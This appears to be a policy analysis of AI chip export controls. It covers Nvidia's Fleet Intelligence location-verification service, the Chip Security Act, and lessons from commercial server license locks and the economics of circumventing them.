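No chipmaker has adopted an operating license, but Nvidia already runs a service, Fleet Intelligence, that can report where its AI chips are. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as an option for data center owners, and announced on November 30, 2026, that it would require cloud companies outside the United States to use it. Congress was then close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make some form of tracking a condition of exporting AI chips. Neither Nvidia's requirement nor the bill would let anyone switch a chip off.

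### What the software does

Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia opened to all customers in May 2026, is mainly a monitoring tool. According to Nvidia's announcement post, the customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server with GPUs. The agent reads power use, temperature, utilization and faults, and streams them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent cannot change the server's settings. Nvidia charges nothing for the service and has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it collects. The measurements resemble those Dell sells with its Datacenter tier, but Dell's controllers send their data to a computer the owner chooses, while Nvidia's agent sends its data to Nvidia.

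Once a day, or when the customer asks, the service also checks that each GPU is genuine:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs them with a credential that traces back to Nvidia's root of trust.
3. The agent sends the signed evidence to Nvidia's attestation service.
4. The attestation service compares the evidence with the values Nvidia expects for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail.

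This supplies the attestation that Dell's telemetry lacks, since a customer cannot invent a chip or edit its signed measurements. But the owner can still leave machines out, so a company that ran the agent on 900 of its 1,000 GPUs would get 900 passes. The check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the service monitors the chip but does not verify it.

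### Location from signal delay

Nvidia's May post does not explain how the service locates a chip. In December 2025, TRT World reported that, according to an Nvidia official, the software would estimate a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the general method, often called ping-based verification. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a signal to the chip. The chip answers with its signed identity, and the landmark times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the answer takes time $t$, the chip's distance $d$ from the landmark satisfies

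$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where $c$ is about 300 kilometers per millisecond.

Suppose a chip should be in Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore. An answer after 6 milliseconds puts the chip within 900 kilometers of the landmark. If a smuggler had taken it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, the answer would take at least 17 milliseconds. In practice it would take longer, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight.

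A chip's owner can delay its answer but not speed it up, so a quick answer is good evidence of where the chip is, while a slow one may only mean a congested network. Every extra millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign, adds 150 kilometers to the radius of the area where the chip could be. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by an AI safety advocacy group, says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the figure at 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took it from another news site. Either is precise enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighboring data centers it is in.

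Country-level precision would still help the regulator. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS proposal for operating licenses, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) that BIS, the export control agency, has no idea which chips to investigate once they are overseas. Location checks would at least separate chips that very probably had not been smuggled from those that deserve a closer look.

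To fool the timing check, a smuggler would have to copy the signing key out of the chip and use it on a computer in Malaysia, because relaying messages to the real chip would add delay. Copying the key is hard but may be possible, since RAND found that the H100's security features do not protect it from physical attack. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, another defense of the bill, concedes that software methods are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large projects, which would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

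The method is cheap, although estimates of its cost differ. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer attributes to IAPS an estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest figure is small for an industry in which one large data center costs billions. CSET concluded in September 2026 that ping-based checks were the cheapest option in the bill, according to Infobae, relaying *MIT Technology Review*.

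Delay measurements begin only once someone has installed and connected a chip. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that they show little while chips are in shipping or storage, and that smugglers often divert chips at that stage. Erich Grunewald, an IAPS researcher, told Transformer that a shell company in a country such as Malaysia typically imports the GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Such a company would never install an agent, so the system can catch it only if someone treats a chip that has never reported as a warning.

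A chip's location also does not show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent computing time in a data center in Malaysia, and every chip there would pass a location check. The Commerce Department addressed this separately with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license for some shipments if the receiving data center provides a lot of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

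### From an option to a requirement

In May 2025, Nvidia was still saying publicly that it could not track its products after selling them, according to Reuters. Seven months later it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers could choose to install. *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, reported Nvidia's assurance that the tool only observes and cannot be used as a back door or a kill switch. Nvidia confirmed that it could show which country a chip was in but did not say whether it would use this against smuggling, Infobae reports. When *MIT Technology Review* asked again in early October 2026, Nvidia replied that the diversion found so far was negligible compared with the computing capacity China already had.

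The November 30 announcement came three days before chief executive Jensen Huang was due to face senators' questions about how Nvidia's chips had reached China. The requirement applies to neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. Nvidia described the tool as a way for them to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* described the requirement as covering "some" overseas cloud providers.

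In Nvidia's release, Voltgrid News found no start date, no list of chip models and no statement of what happens to an operator that declines. Nvidia also did not state there whether BIS will see the data outside audits. The software cannot slow or stop a chip, so Nvidia's leverage presumably lies in refusing further sales or support. The requirement resembles HP's 2014 condition on firmware updates if it extends to GPUs that neoclouds already own. If it covers only new orders, buyers will know about it before they pay.

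Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, but no outside party has checked that figure. The company has not published how many GPUs it has sold in total. For scale, the CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the House version. On June 28, 2026, Huizenga offered a revised text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), for the House defense bill. The amendment would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data center chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a country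 under a US arms embargo or to another country that Commerce names.

Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, and could vary them by region and by company:

- Inspectors periodically audit or count the chips at the approved site.
- A US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, periodically attests that every chip is accounted for. A US company must show that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
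- A landmark server checks each chip's location by signal delay.
- Commerce approves some other method that gives significant confidence.

Operators of isolated networks could therefore comply without connecting their chips to an outside network, much as Cisco's offline customers carry license files by hand. But Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so an operator could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The Act's wording supports her objection, although Commerce could still require surprise visits in its regulations.

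The text gives Commerce these deadlines:

| Time after the bill becomes law | Commerce's task | Date if that happens at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations | September 2027 |
| One year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism | December 2027 |
| Two years, then yearly for three years | Assess whether to strengthen the mechanisms | From December 2028 |
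| Two years after completing an assessment | Last date to require stronger mechanisms, if it chooses to | December 2030, for the first assessment |

Rehman points out that the 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms. The June amendment loosened the requirements further. The March committee text, as she quotes it, required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm a chip's location, but under the June amendment the rule "may" include that duty. This matters because the main sign that a smuggler has taken a chip is that it stops responding.

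Violating the requirements would count as violating the existing export control law. Commerce could keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user, but would not have to. It could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and two further conditions were met. It would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures justifying the decision.

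The bill does not prohibit kill switches, although the CAIS Action Fund, which supports it, writes that it "explicitly forbids" them. Under the June text, nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. The same clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. Anything like the operating licenses that Representative Bill Foster wants would probably still need a separate law.

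### The committee vote and the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, but reports of the vote differ. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, in which individual votes aren't recorded. *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, from Bill Huizenga's office, gives a unanimous 42–0. The official action line, as CongressDocket reproduces it, also gives 42–0 "by the Yeas and Nays", a recorded vote. Both reports can be right, because the committee postponed its recorded votes until later, according to Govly's summary of the meeting. The reporter probably heard the initial voice vote, and the 42–0 is the formal result.

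In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argued that a country exporting advanced AI chips needs confidence that they do not reach the Chinese military. Huizenga presented the bill as a way to spread existing good security practices, and tied it to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which had called for exploring location verification. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of Supermicro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, which made the case for the bill more urgent.

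Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy law that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported in Bloomberg on December 4, 2026, that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to include it, after House and Senate leaders had agreed. Her sources, describing private negotiations, said that the bill and two related measures on chip exports had changed little. As of that report, negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it, so the provisions could still differ from Huizenga's June version.

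### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." In a July 2025 letter, it and other industry groups had asked for a full feasibility review before any legislation.

Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's own view. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he said that Nvidia's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this." He added that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it. Other evidence is stronger. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia now plans to require its customers to use such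 a tool. Google already tracks AI chips across its own data centers, according to two Reuters sources.

"Potentially infeasible" is therefore the weakest part of the association's objection, especially since the bill would also accept inspections. "Untested" is a stronger criticism, because no independent party has published results on how often Fleet Intelligence would place a chip wrongly, or how it performs against an owner who tries to deceive it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls location technologies brittle and untested at scale. A false alarm rate of 1 percent would wrongly flag 1,000 of the 100,000 GPUs the tool now covers, and BIS has few staff to follow them up.

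Nvidia may also have a conflict of interest, because it runs the servers that time the signals and judges whether a chip passes, while earning money on every chip it sells. The CAIS Action Fund quotes White House adviser David Sacks accusing companies of deliberately ignoring smuggling because it is profitable. The bill would let Commerce verify locations itself, which would help if the agency used that power.

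### Back doors, kill switches and trust

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip in July 2025 and has questioned whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denied this and said publicly, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

By Nvidia's published description, Fleet Intelligence is neither a back door nor a kill switch, because the customer installs the agent and can read its code, and the agent cannot change the server. The Chinese concern still has some basis, since a foreign operator's data goes to an American company and possibly on to an American regulator. The data includes power use and utilization, which reveal more about a data center's activity than its location does. Nvidia has published the agent's code but not the code of the chip's firmware, so buyers have to trust Nvidia about the firmware.

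The CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks would collect far less data than chip companies already gather from their customers. This is a fair answer to the claim that the bill would create a new kind of surveillance, but it won't reassure a government that objects to the existing collection too.

Nvidia's defense also relies on customers controlling the software. The CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as writing that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." The November requirement removes part of that control for neoclouds abroad. They will still install the agent themselves, but they can no longer refuse it without risking whatever penalty Nvidia sets. A mandatory monitoring agent is still not a kill switch, but the argument that customers are free to choose no longer holds for these neoclouds.

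Opponents also compare the bill with the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in the 1990s, with keys that let law enforcement read private messages. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law notes that only one commercial phone ever included it. The technical parallel is poor because a location check doesn't read messages. The commercial parallel deserves more attention, since buyers can avoid a product they distrust whether or not the distrust is justified.

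### What foreign buyers might do

Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, makes this commercial argument. In 1998 he voted to put American satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of those rules. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, and cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

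The satellite case is a precedent for customers leaving, but the restriction was much stricter than a location check. Huawei's figures are weak evidence about the effect of tracking because they cover sales inside China, where US rules already bar Nvidia's best chips. A better test would be whether data centers in Malaysia or the Gulf states switch suppliers after Nvidia's requirement takes effect, but there is no evidence on that yet.

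Richard Rudometkin is vice president of sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with an operation in Malaysia. On the day of the announcement, he told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that he worried Commerce's November rules were putting honest, already vetted customers through another layer of compliance and "vilifying an entire region". He was much more willing to accept Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval for their GPUs, saying "then, by all means, we're going to do it."

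He is one seller, and he spoke before Nvidia had published any terms. But his condition matches a provision in the bill that requires Commerce to recommend where it could relax export controls for chips that carry a security mechanism. Dell blocked drives and HP restricted firmware without offering customers anything new in return, but a neocloud in Malaysia that accepted tracking might get chips it could not otherwise buy.

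## What the cases share and how AI data centers differ

Neither Nvidia's tracking tool nor the Chip Security Act would stop a chip from computing, so the commercial feature locks remain the main evidence of what happens when a vendor withholds a function from a machine the customer owns.

| Case | What the vendor locked | Where the check runs | What the permission covers | Expiry | Known circumvention | Customers' response |
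|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPE iLO Advanced | Remote screen, virtual media, directory login | Controller firmware | A type of server, not one machine | None, except trials | One key reused on many servers | Mild complaints over two decades |
| Dell iDRAC tiers | Similar functions, plus telemetry | Controller firmware | One service tag and server generation | None, except trials | None confirmed | Mostly tolerated |
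| Dell drive block (2010) | Other makers' drives | Storage card firmware | Dell's own drives | None | Unclear | Protest; Dell lifted it within about six months |
| Supermicro remote updates | Remote BIOS installation | Controller firmware | One board | None | Shared secret defeated in 2018 | Scattered complaints; free on later boards |
| Intel On Demand | Accelerators in the processor | Processor | One processor | None for one-time licenses | None known | Criticism; Intel left it out of Xeon 6 |
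| Nvidia virtual GPU | Sharing a GPU among virtual machines | Driver and license server | A number of simultaneous users | About a day, then renewal | Published driver bypasses | Accepted as a running cost |
| Nvidia mining limit (2021) | Full speed while mining | Driver and card | A card model | None | Mining software recovered the speed by 2022 | Miners worked around it |
| Cisco HSECK9 | Encryption above 250 Mbps | Router software | One router | None | No documented forgery | Little public evidence |

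In every case the vendor withheld the function from ordinary customers who did not try to get around the lock. Vendors can also issue licenses for single machines as routine administration, as Dell, Supermicro, Intel and Cisco have done. The main difficulty comes when hardware fails.

People who got around a lock did so cheaply and without a laboratory, so the cases include no serious physical attack, successful or not. Dell's and Intel's signed licenses have no confirmed bypass, but hardly anyone had a strong reason to look for one.

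Customers protested most when a vendor put a new condition on equipment they already owned or believed they should be free to configure. This generalization is based on two disputes, HP's over firmware in 2014 and Dell's over drives in 2010, which ended differently.

Most of the features that would distinguish an operating license for AI chips appear in only one case each. Nvidia's virtual GPU license is the only one that needs regular renewal, and Cisco's key is the only one that enforces export law. Only Intel put the check inside the main processor, in a product that did not last. The mining limit was the only one that people could earn money every day by defeating, and they did defeat it.

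### When breaking a lock pays

An attacker pays a fixed cost $F$ once, to find a method, and then a cost $c$ to apply it to each device. If each unlocked device brings a gain $V$, an attack on $n$ devices pays when

$$F + nc < nV, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad n > \frac{F}{V-c} \quad \text{and} \quad V > c.$$

An attacker who bypasses a management license gains the price of that license. HPE gives an indicative price of $287.45 for iLO Advanced with one year of support and about $337 with three. Resellers can charge less. For example, CDW's American store page, *HPE Integrated Lights-Out Advanced*, shows a list price of $467 for the three-year license and a sale price of $279.99.

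For a restricted AI server, the gain is roughly the difference between its price in the United States and its price in China, where Nvidia may not sell it. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters in April that a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $550,000 in the United States and about $1 million in China. Their sources said the prices in late 2025 were around $500,000 and 4 million yuan ($586,000 at the article's exchange rate). By late November 2026, sellers in Shenzhen were quoting $3 million to $3.4 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, citing the *Washington Post*.

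The table uses those prices for the gain, with $3 million and $550,000 for November. It assumes that applying the method costs $50 per server for the management license and $100,000 per server for the AI chips, plus one of two fixed costs.

| Lock | Gain per server (from sourced prices) | Servers needed, fixed cost of $1 million | Servers needed, fixed cost of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLO Advanced license | $287 | 4,212 | About 421,000 |
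| B300 server, late 2025 | $86,000 | Never pays | Never pays |
| B300 server, April 2026 | $450,000 | 3 | 286 |
| B300 server, November 2026 | $2,450,000 | 1 | 43 |

Some large companies own more than 4,212 HPE servers, enough to make the cheaper attack on a management license profitable before counting the risk of an audit and of damage to their relationship with a supplier. If a company values that risk at more than $237 per server, the attack is unprofitable however many servers it owns. This probably explains why the weak locks in the table survived commercially.

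The Chinese price quotes need more caution than the American license prices. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* relays a report by the *New York Post*, which could not verify the listings, and people in the trade warned that many sellers might be middlemen or scammers. *倒卖B300* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), follows a trader who flew to Shenzhen to find B300 servers. He met 40 or 50 people outside a hotel where an owner of some servers was supposedly staying, and everyone he asked was a middleman like himself. After two months he had not closed a deal.

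Still, several reports show quotes rising. Caijing recorded quotes of 5.5 to 7 million yuan in April and more than 17 million by October 10, about $2.5 million at the April exchange rate. Even if exaggeration, middlemen and transport accounted for four-fifths of the November gap, the gain would be $490,000 per server, and an attack with a fixed cost of $100 million would be profitable from 257 servers.

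Smuggling already happens on a larger scale than that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that smugglers took about 466,000 AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025, with a plausible range from 211,000 to 1.1 million. At eight chips per server, the central estimate would fill about 58,000 servers. One broker's order in Epoch AI's list of reported cases was for 2,400 chips, enough for 300 servers.

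Dividing the first inequality by the number of devices gives

$$\frac{F}{n} + c < V.$$

When an attacker has many devices, the fixed cost per device approaches zero, and only the cost of attacking each additional device can deter them. At the November quotes, that cost would have to exceed $306,000 per GPU. A firmware flaw, leaked key or shared secret costs a lot to find and almost nothing to reuse, so a lock with any of these weaknesses fails at scale. Locks that force an attacker to work on every chip separately, as Petrie's thousands of security blocks are meant to do, have a better chance.

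The gain from breaking a lock also depends on enforcement. Under the assumed costs, breaking one would not have been profitable at any scale in late 2025, but a year later it would have been profitable for a few dozen servers or more. Reuters' sources attributed the spring price rise partly to a smuggling crackdown that sharply reduced supply. A lock that kept smuggled chips from working would make working chips scarcer and raise the reward for breaking it. Widespread unlocking would lower the price again, but only after the first attackers had recovered their costs.

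### Buyers who could say no

An administrator who finds iLO Advanced too expensive can use the free tier, and most owners of Intel's processors could ignore On Demand. Complaints have been mild partly because those who objected most did not buy, and they lost little by refusing. If the law required a license on AI chips, the same people could only turn to foreign suppliers or evade the requirement.

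The contrast is weaker in some of the commercial cases. Cisco's customers cannot refuse the 250 Mbps limit and still have a fast encrypting router, and most seem to accept it. HPE includes iLO Advanced with its Synergy compute modules (servers that share a chassis), and customers cannot add or remove the license. A government could likewise have chips delivered with a license installed. This would avoid friction at the start, but an operating license expires, so the buyer would face the requirement at the first renewal.

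The vendor's interest differs too. HPE earns more when its license lock works, whereas a chipmaker with a working export lock loses the sales that would have gone through smugglers and also pays to build the lock. Legal liability and reputation give chipmakers reasons to build one anyway, but they seem unlikely to spend heavily on it without a further reason.

In 2024, CNAS proposed such a reason, which it called advance export market commitments. The Commerce Department would promise chip companies access to foreign markets if they built specified security features into their products. For example, the department might agree not to extend controls to new countries, or relax its usual refusal of licenses for lower-risk customers in China. This is closer to a commercial bargain than a bare mandate. It would depend on successive administrations keeping the promise, because companies design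 chips years before selling them.

### When a license lapses

When Bernard's company lost its iDRAC license after a board replacement, its staff waited three days for the features to return, but the server could keep doing its ordinary work. Three days without computation on an AI server would cost more. Reuters reported in April that Chinese companies were paying up to 190,000 yuan (about $27,800) a month, or $915 a day, to rent a B300 server on a one-year contract.

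At that rate, losing one server for a day costs more than three times as much as a permanent iLO Advanced license. A three-day lapse across 1,000 servers would cost about $2.7 million. The rate is from the top of a tight market, but rents elsewhere may not be much lower. In June, Tom's Hardware reported on a *Financial Times* survey that found Chinese rates matching or exceeding American ones.

This difference is better supported than the others. The vendors could tolerate slow portals, manual reassignments and wrongly rejected files because a failure rarely stopped anyone's main work. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how reliable a renewal service for AI chips would have to be. Cisco's router is the closest case, since losing its code limits encrypted traffic to 250 Mbps, but a correctly installed code does not expire.

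### Customers who never call support

HPE's volume customers report their own license counts partly because they need HPE for spare parts, updates and help when a server fails. Nvidia has tried to use the same dependence against smugglers. It told Reuters that it gives diverted systems no service or support and called unlawful diversion "a recipe for failure."

Prices suggest that this threat has limited force. In November, sellers were quoting up to six times the American price for machines that come without Nvidia's support. One seller told the *Washington Post* that his clients included people from Russia and Iran, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese traders said that even servers built on the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, had risen from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June. Buyers evidently expect to keep a machine running without the manufacturer, or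 to find someone local who can.

Vendors do have some power over illicit buyers, though. According to Epoch AI, the broker's order for 2,400 chips was so large that Nvidia required an inspection visit to make sure the customer installed the equipment properly. A smuggler placing a big order has to look like an ordinary customer, at least until delivery. Nvidia can also act before a sale. According to Hindustan Times, the *New York Post* reported that Nvidia had asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

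After delivery, the vendor has little left to withhold, and it may be unable to enforce its contract against the buyer. HPE's contracts work because a court in the customer's country would enforce them. Epoch AI writes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, though Caijing warns that traders face legal risks in both China and the United States.

An operating license is attractive mainly because it would replace this missing relationship with something the chip needs every few days. But enforcement would then depend entirely on the license, whereas in the commercial cases it also relies on audits, contracts and support.

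### Which controllers AI servers carry

A management controller is also the wrong place to put a lock on computation. It can report on the GPUs and cut the server's power, but it is not involved in their calculations, and the server maker chooses which controller to install.

HPE's range shows how much this varies within one company:

| HPE server | Accelerators | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| XD685 | Eight Nvidia H200, B200 or B300 GPUs, or eight AMD MI355X | iLO 6 |
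| XD690 | Eight Nvidia B300 GPUs | A generic controller with the Redfish interface |
| A third model, with fifth-generation Intel processors | Eight Nvidia H200 GPUs | A generic controller with the Redfish interface |

A customer can therefore buy eight B300 chips from HPE with or without iLO, and an iLO license can't enforce anything on a machine without iLO. HPE also doesn't put its newest controller, iLO 7, in all its AI machines. According to HPE, the XD685 has iLO 6, as do the DL380a and DL384, which are designed for GPUs and belong to HPE's latest ProLiant generation. Most of that generation has iLO 7, which includes a tamper-resistant enclave.

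Dell's eight-GPU servers carry iDRAC, with the Datacenter tier by default, and Supermicro's carry Supermicro's own controller. According to Epoch AI, Dell, Asus and Supermicro all appear in a *Financial Times* report on the Chinese black market, Supermicro repeatedly. A smuggled Dell server of this kind probably arrives with its paid license already installed, and the license stays valid because it is bound to a service tag that travels with the machine. Dell's lock therefore does not hinder smuggling, even though it works as designed.

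Nvidia supplies the eight GPUs of such a server on one board, called HGX, which several server makers build into their own machines. If someone moved that board into another compatible server, a lock in the original server's controller would not move with it.

The controller could still play a limited part. HPE lists separate power domains for the GPUs on servers that support them, so a controller might be able to cut power to the accelerators and leave the rest of the server running. iLO can also authenticate some components using the SPDM standard. If a component fails the check or does not support it, iLO changes the server's security status to "Risk." This warning helps owners detect counterfeit parts, but it would not stop an owner who installed them knowingly.

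### Operators that replace the controller's firmware

The largest operators may not run the server maker's firmware at all. In 2018, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Intel jointly took up OpenBMC, an open-source alternative, as a Linux Foundation project. It is unclear what share of these companies' AI servers now run it, but there is enough demand for HPE to sell to it. HPE's *OpenBMC* page offers service providers select ProLiant servers on which they can run their own OpenBMC firmware. These customers keep the protection of HPE's silicon root of trust and can switch back to iLO later.

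HPE says customers who run their own firmware should have engineers who can develop, test and maintain it from source code, the ability to manage and sign security certificates, and a dedicated security officer. A small firm would spend far more on one engineer than on the $287 license it wants to avoid. A company with 100,000 servers might want its own firmware anyway, to keep its servers consistent across suppliers and to inspect the code.

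Because a secure controller accepts only signed firmware, such a customer needs the controller to accept a new authority. HPE says that it added a secure element, a small protected chip, to the system board of iLO 6 servers "to enable transfer of ownership." IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* describes the usual arrangement:

1. The manufacturer ships the server with its own firmware and a hierarchy of keys. At the top is the owner's key.
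2. The owner usually does not sign the firmware directly. It signs other keys, and the holders of those keys sign the firmware, which lets the owner delegate the work.
3. The settings at delivery determine whether someone else may take over as owner, either by being physically present at the machine or through an authenticated remote service.

Once a customer has taken over the firmware, its engineers decide what goes into it and can leave out HPE's license check. HPE gives up the lock voluntarily because these customers buy servers in bulk and might otherwise choose a maker that lets them run their own code.

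A government that relied on the controller could not be so relaxed. The companies with the most AI chips are the best able to replace the controller's firmware, so a rule enforced by that firmware would bind them only as long as they chose to include it in their version. The manufacturer could disable ownership transfer, as the third step allows, but cloud companies would then lose a security measure they value and have to trust firmware they cannot change.

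OpenBMC does not replace the Nvidia-signed firmware inside the GPU, which is a good reason to put any lock on computation in the accelerator itself. The management controller cases offer no direct experience with locks there.

### What could transfer

The best argument for the precedent is that vendors have spent two decades learning how to get each license to the right machine, even one that never connects to the internet, and how to replace the license when a part fails. A licensing office for AI chips could copy Cisco's procedure for isolated routers or Nvidia's for day-long licenses, or hire the people who run those procedures.

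The mistakes are as useful as the successes, because a designer who had studied Supermicro's shared secret and HPE's volume keys would avoid both errors.

Such locks can be useful even if some people can break them. Epoch AI's list of alleged smugglers includes a college student with six chips, who could never recover a fixed cost of even $1 million for breaking a lock. However, anyone able to pay that cost could sell the method to others, as the makers of mining software in effect did, and the student would then need to pay only a share of the cost.

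The scale of AI data centers would strain licensing procedures. Dell issues one license for the life of a server. Under Petrie's firmware design, a chip running continuously would need a new license about every eight days, or 47 a year, so a million chips would need roughly 130,000 licenses a day. A computer could easily sign that many, but if one renewal in a thousand went wrong (an assumed rate), support staff would face 130 new cases a day, each involving an expensive chip about to stop.

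### What probably could not

The argument against the precedent is that HPE's and Dell's locks were never tested under the conditions AI hardware would face. They protect a few hundred or a few thousand dollars per server from customers who have contracts and something to lose. An AI server in the break-even table is worth up to $2.45 million to someone who has no contract and nothing to lose. In the mining case, where strangers could earn daily income by breaking the lock, it lasted little more than a year, even though a graphics card earned far less than an AI server does.

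Customers' acceptance of paid consoles is also a poor guide to whether they would accept an operating license for AI hardware. They put up with a paid console because it was optional and modestly priced, and their servers worked without it. An operating license would be mandatory, and the hardware would not work without it, whatever the license cost.

Security could at least be tested before anyone relies on it. CNAS recommended a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the hardware security features of today's AI chips, along with a program of authorized attacks. The results would be better evidence about an operating license than another decade of iLO sales. But a prize would have to compete with the black market. Under the costs assumed above, someone who could unlock 100 servers at the November quotes would gain $235 million before paying for the discovery. A prize of a few million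 dollars would attract researchers who would never have sold the method, but it might not persuade the others to report it.
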